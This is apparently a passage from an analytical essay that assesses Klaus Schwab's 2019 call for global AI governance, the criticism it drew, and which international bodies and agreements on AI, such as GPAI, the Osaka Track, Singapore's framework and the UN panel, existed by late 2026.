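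The positions of Soros and Wang pose a serious problem for Schwab's proposal for agreed limits. Soros most wanted to forbid states from using AI to monitor their own people, but Wang had counted this among the choices each country makes for itself. China would not join an agreement that covered such surveillance, but omitting it would leave Soros's greatest fear unaddressed. Soros was a private citizen, but Pompeo's attack on China's economic model suggests that the American government was no closer to Wang's position.

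Governments could still reach a smaller agreement on uses of technology that threaten other countries, such as attacks on computer networks or weapons that fire without human approval. Sovereignty is a weaker objection here because each side has reason to fear the other side's use of them. Schwab's essay didn't separate these uses from domestic ones, although it put cybersecurity first on its list.

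Soros ended with a hope similar to Schwab's. He said that if Xi and Trump were no longer in power, the two "cyber-superpowers" might cooperate more, and one could dream of a treaty like the one that created the United Nations. Both men took the post-war settlement as their model, but Soros expected political change to come first, while Schwab feared that technology would advance too quickly to wait for it.

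### A race, a talking shop or a timely theme

Kempe thought the real story of the week was the race between the United States and China, and that China was winning. By his figures, Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017. He also cited a survey of about 1,400 chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, in which 84% of Chinese executives expected AI to have a greater long-term impact than the internet, compared with 38% of Americans. A quarter of the Chinese executives said they already used AI broadly, compared with 5% of the Americans. He called for a national campaign like the American response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957.

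The survey measured enthusiasm and executives' own accounts of their companies, which are weak evidence about who makes the best technology. Kempe's forecast that China would take "the commanding heights of AI" had not come true by late 2026, when American companies still released the strongest models. His column is better evidence of a mood that made limits harder to agree on, because a country that thinks it is losing a race will suspect that any limit locks in its rival's lead. Kempe wanted the United States to join the talks on data rules and also to race harder, but he did not discuss how racing harder might harm the talks.

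In *Davos buzzword* (2019), Andreas Becker, a business editor at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, called "Globalization 4.0" the Forum's latest buzzword and a tired analogy to software updates. He also argued that disputes about trade, climate and refugees were multiplying while the Forum called for cooperation, and that voters had elected leaders who openly opposed multilateral solutions. He left open whether the Forum was "just a very high-level talking shop or an agent of change", but gave it some credit for offering stage time to activists with smaller projects, such as reducing waste in Japanese towns.

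The historian Quinn Slobodian followed the meeting through news and social media. In Wellesley College's *Wellesley Professor Discusses Global Economics in Wake of Davos* (2019), he said that people at Davos could now discuss inequality openly, which would once have caused surprise, but were timid about policies to reduce it. The programme had one session on tax avoidance, reportedly with a small audience, and people in the hall laughed at a proposal for a 70% top rate of income tax in the United States. Wang's speech is consistent with his account, since Wang told the meeting to make the pie bigger rather than stop for a "futile debate" about dividing it.

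Slobodian's criticism applies less well to Schwab, who proposed taxing digital platforms, or to Merkel, who supported the OECD's work on such taxes in her speech. But the poor attendance at the tax session suggests that the people who would pay these taxes were not eager to discuss them.

Harris Gleckman of the University of Massachusetts has long criticized multistakeholder governance, in which companies and civil society make rules alongside governments. He was responding to an earlier Forum plan, the Global Redesign Initiative of 2009–2010. According to an account of his argument in Common Dreams (2016), this approach makes voluntary codes the norm instead of binding international standards, except where those standards protect trade and finance. The Transnational Institute's *Multi-stakeholderism* (2016) went further and described the plan as a call to marginalize intergovernmental decision-making.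 Carnegie Council's *Multi-stakeholder Governance Seeks to Dislodge Multilateralism* (2013) was milder and called multistakeholder governance a "partial replacement" for such decision-making.

In a November 2019 interview with Fries (2019), Gleckman discussed a partnership agreement between the United Nations and the Forum. Civil society groups had petitioned the UN to end the agreement, which they called "a form of corporate capture".

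Gleckman's criticism only partly fits the 2019 proposals. Schwab wanted governments to lead, and the Forum's white paper listed nearly 60 initiatives run by governments or intergovernmental bodies. But the same paper praised 45 multistakeholder initiatives, and the Forum ran or had links to 25 of them, according to the World Economic Forum. The Forum therefore had an interest in recommending more of what it already provided. A further risk with AI is that companies would help write the rules that should restrain them.

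Other commentators welcomed the theme. Cornelia Meyer, an economist and business consultant, wrote in *Arab News* that Schwab and his team "were on to something". In *Anti-globalists should be careful what they wish for*, she pointed out that protesters had attacked globalization for two decades without being heard, and that the argument had now reached even Davos. She conceded that Trump was right about some unfair trade practices, but warned that supply chains were so closely connected that breaking up the trading system would hurt the United States as much as China. She praised the choice of subject but did not discuss the proposed architecture. Diplomatic Courier's *Davos Was All About Globalization 4.0, So What Does It Mean?* (2019) endorsed the call to redesign institutions "from the ground up", using Schwab's own words.

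### Was globalization bound to deepen?

Jennifer Johns, who teaches international business at the University of Bristol, argued in *Davos* that the Forum treated globalization as an unstoppable force and never asked whether the new version was desirable. She suspected that the Forum had chosen technology as a theme because it looks apolitical, at a time when nationalism, migration and the environment were more urgent. Schwab had said that globalization would deepen as countries linked their digital systems, but Johns replied that technological nationalism and rising trade barriers suggested otherwise.

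She was too harsh about the politics, since Schwab's essay discusses populism, disinformation and the power of large companies, which are all political subjects. But she was right about the sense of inevitability. Schwab again told the opening session that globalization was "a fact", according to the World Economic Forum's *Inclusive Globalization Must Work for All* (2019). The next day, on stage with him, Wang called it "an irreversible historical trend", according to CGTN's *Dialogue between Klaus Schwab and Wang Qishan at Davos 2019* (2019).

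Trade figures at the time supported Johns. The Economist examined a dozen measures of global integration in January 2019 and found that eight were stagnating or in retreat, and that seven of those had lost momentum around 2008. Trade had fallen from 61% of world output in 2008 to 58%. Excluding China and the other emerging markets, it had been flat at about 60%. Schwab had conceded in his essay that trade was no longer rising as a share of output, so he and Johns disagreed mainly about whether digital flows would make up for it.

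Schwab was right about data, since the use of international bandwidth kept growing fast. But he predicted a growing flow of ideas and services, which bandwidth doesn't measure. Services are also harder to sell across borders than goods, according to an *Economist* editorial from the week of the meeting, quoted in Naughton's *Slowbalisation*. The fairest test of Schwab's forecast would be the value of the services that companies sell abroad online.

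Barriers to trade in goods have since risen well beyond what Johns described. In April 2025, the United States announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Tariffs on goods don't apply to data or remote office work, so digital integration can deepen even as trade in goods declines. But governments can also restrict digital links. Soros wanted Washington to crack down on ZTE and Huawei because he thought they would pose a security risk if they dominated the market for 5G mobile networks.

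## What did the Forum propose to build for AI, and how much exists now?

The Forum's April 2019 white paper was the obvious place to expand on the two sentences about AI in Schwab's essay. Richard Samans, who signed its preface, called it "an actionable roadmap". It covers technology, trade, finance, the oceans, jobs and company boards, and has about a page on AI. The paper was not an official Forum position, so it committed nobody to carrying out its proposals.

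### Design parameters and soft law

The white paper has eight "design parameters", which are questions for anyone who designs or runs an institution:

- Outcome-oriented: does it produce results, or mainly administer procedures?
- Multidimensional: does it involve companies, researchers, civil society and local governments as well as states?
- Agile: does it use the full range of tools, from treaties to voluntary standards?
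- Interoperable: can it work under different political and economic systems?
- Resilient and sustainable: have its designers tested it against known risks and long-term trends, especially in the environment?
- Human-centred and trust-enhancing: have they considered who might lose from it?
- Technologically robust: will it still work if technology shifts within one to three years?
- Integrated and anchored: does it belong to a larger strategy, perhaps under an international organization?

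These are sensible questions, and the one about technology suits AI particularly well. But none of them is about whether members keep their promises or how the others would find out.

For new technology, Samans and his colleagues leaned towards starting with soft law, such as standards and guidelines. They pointed out that no organization is at the centre of technology governance, and that formal rule-making is often a poor fit for fast-changing technologies. Soft law is easier to test and revise, and small agreed steps could build trust for larger ones. They also expected soft law to lead to formal rules. If they were right, some of the soft law of 2019 should have become formal rules by now.

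The white paper also conflicts with Schwab's essay. Schwab had written that reform would not be enough, but the white paper calls preserving and reinforcing the existing multilateral system "a top priority". That sentence was not in the introduction to the January draft for the Davos meeting. The April version added it, along with two pages on the system's achievements, from eradicating smallpox to phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. By then, the Forum had added several international organizations to the list of those it consulted, which may explain the change.

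### Six proposals for AI

The Forum ran or had links to more than half of the white paper's multistakeholder initiatives. Three of the six items on the AI page were projects of the Forum's own Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which opened in San Francisco in 2017.

The first of these projects was a toolkit to help company boards ask the right questions about AI, including whether to appoint a "chief values officer". The second was a framework for governments that buy AI products. The third, with the UN children's agency UNICEF, was guidance on protecting children who use AI-enabled toys and other devices. The Forum finished all three, publishing the board toolkit in January 2020, the procurement guidelines that June and a toolkit on AI for children in March 2022.

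The other three items came from outside the Forum. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, had started an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. It had grown from 100 experts to more than 250, with new members from countries including China, India and Brazil. The Partnership on AI brought companies together with academics and civil society groups to study the technology's effects. Canada and France were setting up an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence.

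The procurement project probably had the most potential to change what companies do, because a government can write its standards into a contract and suppliers must meet them to win it. The other five projects offered advice or research. None of the six involved an agreement between the United States and China or dealt with the most serious danger on the white paper's list, that AI might increase the risk of nuclear war.

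### From a panel to a partnership

Canada and France intended their panel to give governments a shared source of facts. Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced it in June 2018, and their governments presented a mandate that December. According to the mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request and could become "a global point of reference" on AI research. In May 2019, the French digital minister, Cédric O, was still trying to bring in other countries, especially from the G7 group of rich democracies, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

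The United States at first refused to join the group, which was meant to serve the whole world. White House officials feared that it would harm American technology companies, although it could not regulate them and its recommendations would not be binding. The United States joined in May 2020, the last G7 country to do so, to contain China's influence on AI, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020).

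By then the panel had become the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it on 15 June 2020. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The founders promised in their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to support AI that respects human rights and "our shared democratic values".

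That phrase is hard to reconcile with the white paper's call for institutions that work under different political systems. But it does not seem to be a strict condition, since Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, joined with Malta in February 2026. Their entry brought the membership to 46, and China is still not a member.

The partnership's experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The OECD hosted the secretariat from the start, and the two organizations combined their work on AI in July 2024. Ministers and senior officials still meet, most recently in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs (GPAI, 2026). But the partnership has not moved towards formal rules, and the OECD (2025) lists it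 as "non-binding" in its database of AI initiatives.

In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI principles, G20 leaders endorsed a set of principles drawn from them, according to the OECD. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so they had endorsed the same text on AI within six months of Schwab's essay. This was the closest thing to the agreement he wanted, but the principles are general aims, such as fairness and transparency, and do not specify what states are forbidden to do.

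### Data free flow with trust

In Davos, Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe made a proposal about data, which developers need to train AI. In his speech of 23 January, *Toward a New Era of "Hope-Driven Economy"* (Government of Japan, 2019), he called for "Data Free Flow with Trust", meaning that non-personal data should cross borders freely under rules that people can rely on. He wanted governments to negotiate these rules in a new "Osaka Track", named after the city where Japan would host the G20 that June. He proposed holding the talks "under the roof of the WTO" and hoped they would make the organization more relevant.

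Progress was quick at first. Two days after the speech, a group of WTO members meeting in Davos issued a joint statement on electronic commerce. On 28 June, Abe launched the Osaka Track, seated between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping (The Japan Times, 2019). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (2019) lists 24 signatories, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. By then, 78 WTO members had joined the e-commerce statement, according to Global Affairs Canada (2019), and the signatories hoped for substantial progress in the negotiations by June 2020.

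India, Indonesia and South Africa were the only G20 members that did not sign, and they were also outside the WTO group. South Africa did not join the negotiation, whose agenda other countries had set, even though its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, had said in Davos that he would support an overarching body to set technology standards.

Palit (2019) argued that by staying out of the negotiations, India was giving up the chance to shape the rules to its own benefit. That warning is reasonable when negotiators are about to agree on rules, but India lost little on data flows because they were not close to agreement there. The text they published for an e-commerce agreement in July 2024 left out the free movement of data across borders, and the United States did not support the text.

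The Osaka declaration commits its signatories to discussions and to seeking a "high standard agreement", but it sets no binding rules about data. By signing it, the United States and China showed that they would discuss the subject in the same forum during a tariff war.

### Singapore's guidance for companies

Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework at Davos in January 2019 without waiting for a negotiation. Under this voluntary guidance, companies that use AI should be able to explain decisions they make with it, treat people fairly, and decide how closely a human needs to supervise each kind of decision. A medical diagnosis, for example, may need closer supervision than a film recommendation because a mistake could do much more harm.

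The government issued a second edition at Davos a year later, and in January 2026 it launched a version there for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In the new guidance, the government advises companies to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, decide when a person must approve its actions, and test it before and after release.

The framework is the best example of what Samans and his colleagues liked about soft law, because it has changed with the technology. A 2019 treaty on AI would probably have contained nothing useful about agents, and amending it could have taken years. But after seven years the framework is still voluntary and has not led to formal rules.

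### Global governance in late 2026

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses research on AI's opportunities and risks. This is similar to what Canada and France had planned for their panel, but the UN panel serves all UN members. It does not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI.

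China has promoted its own meetings, including the World AI Conference and a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, both held in Shanghai in July 2026. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, Chen and Gu (2026) report that Xi told the opening ceremony that human wisdom and international consensus should guide AI. They describe China's contribution by starting with its technology, in particular Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and then turn to rules. They seem to argue that a country needs strong AI of its own to have a say in how others use it, which is a reason to compete as well as to negotiate.

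In September 2026 the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue with China and a line of communication for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

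The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. The Davos panel on AI rules had reached much the same loose agreement in 2019. An agreement between presidents matters more, but unless it is written down, neither government can hold the other to a particular meaning.

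France and Canada, which had started the International Panel in 2018, were also among the six countries that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Ten companies signed too, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

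None of these initiatives legally binds any government or company to limit what it does with AI. The UN panel gives advice, the dialogues are meetings, the Paris Call is a set of promises, and Guterres has made a request. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened the only treaty on the subject for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it, but China did not. It binds only the parties that ratify it, does not require them to apply it to national security, and gives them some choice in how they deal with private companies. Companies face binding rules on AI in some places, such as the European Union and California, but legislatures there wrote those rules without a global agreement.

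### The "Intelligent Age"

Schwab kept asking for new institutions after 2019, but changed his name for the era. In January 2022, he wrote about "Governance 4.0", a transformation of institutions and leadership. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Schwab and his colleague Cathy Li called for shared guidelines on generative AI.

By September 2024, Schwab thought the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" was too narrow. In the World Economic Forum's *The Intelligent Age* (2024), he wrote that the world was entering an "Intelligent Age", a revolution of society and not just of industry. He named AI, quantum computing and blockchain, all of which he had discussed under the old name. Mainly the emphasis had changed, since AI had been one of several leading technologies in 2019 and he now called it the "linchpin".

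His proposal changed less. He wanted "international frameworks for the governance of AI", with a voice for every country, and again did not say what they should forbid. In *TIME* in January 2025, he wrote that "we lack a comprehensive framework" for the connected problems of climate change, inequality and geopolitical division. He also argued that whether countries work together matters more than which nation leads in AI. A month later in Dubai, he again urged governments to cooperate, according to the World Governments Summit's *Klaus Schwab outlines role of governments in adapting to 'Intelligent Age' transformation* (2025). Yet in February 2026 he said that power now belongs "to those who control algorithms", as quoted in Republic World's *Intelligence Replaces Energy as Primary Source Of Power* (2026). If he is right about power, governments have a strong reason to care which nation leads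 in AI.

In October 2026, Schwab attended a three-day forum on global governance in Xiong'an, a new city in northern China. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs hosted nearly 400 participants from more than 90 countries and international organizations, a year after Xi proposed a Global Governance Initiative, according to Xinhua's *China hosts global governance forum to pool wisdom for better future* (2026). The state broadcaster interviewed Schwab there for CCTV News' *总台记者专访世界经济论坛创始人施瓦布* (2026). It published the interview in Chinese, so its direct quotations of him are probably translations.

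In those quoted answers, Schwab said that people had long discussed reforming global governance but made very little progress. He called Xi's initiative an important foundation that now needed detailed plans, and praised a Chinese proposal for a research centre on global governance. He said that technology must not be above the law, and that countries had to build protections quickly so that AI and other new technologies would benefit everyone.

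According to CCTV News' paraphrase, Schwab thinks that humanity has only a short time to steer the change, and that the world urgently needs a system of governance to deal with the real risk of AI systems getting out of control. If the paraphrase is accurate, his view of the danger has changed a great deal, because the 2019 essay did not discuss loss of control.

There is some reason for caution, because a state broadcaster reporting on a Chinese diplomatic event had an interest in presenting a famous foreign guest as a supporter of China's plans. China Daily's *世界经济论坛创始人施瓦布：中国将成为人工智能领域的主要力量* (2026) summarizes a second interview, in which Schwab reportedly called for international dialogue, based on China's own AI governance initiative, to make AI safe, reliable and controllable. That summary does not quote him directly either, and "controllable" is a standard word in Chinese government statements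 on AI.
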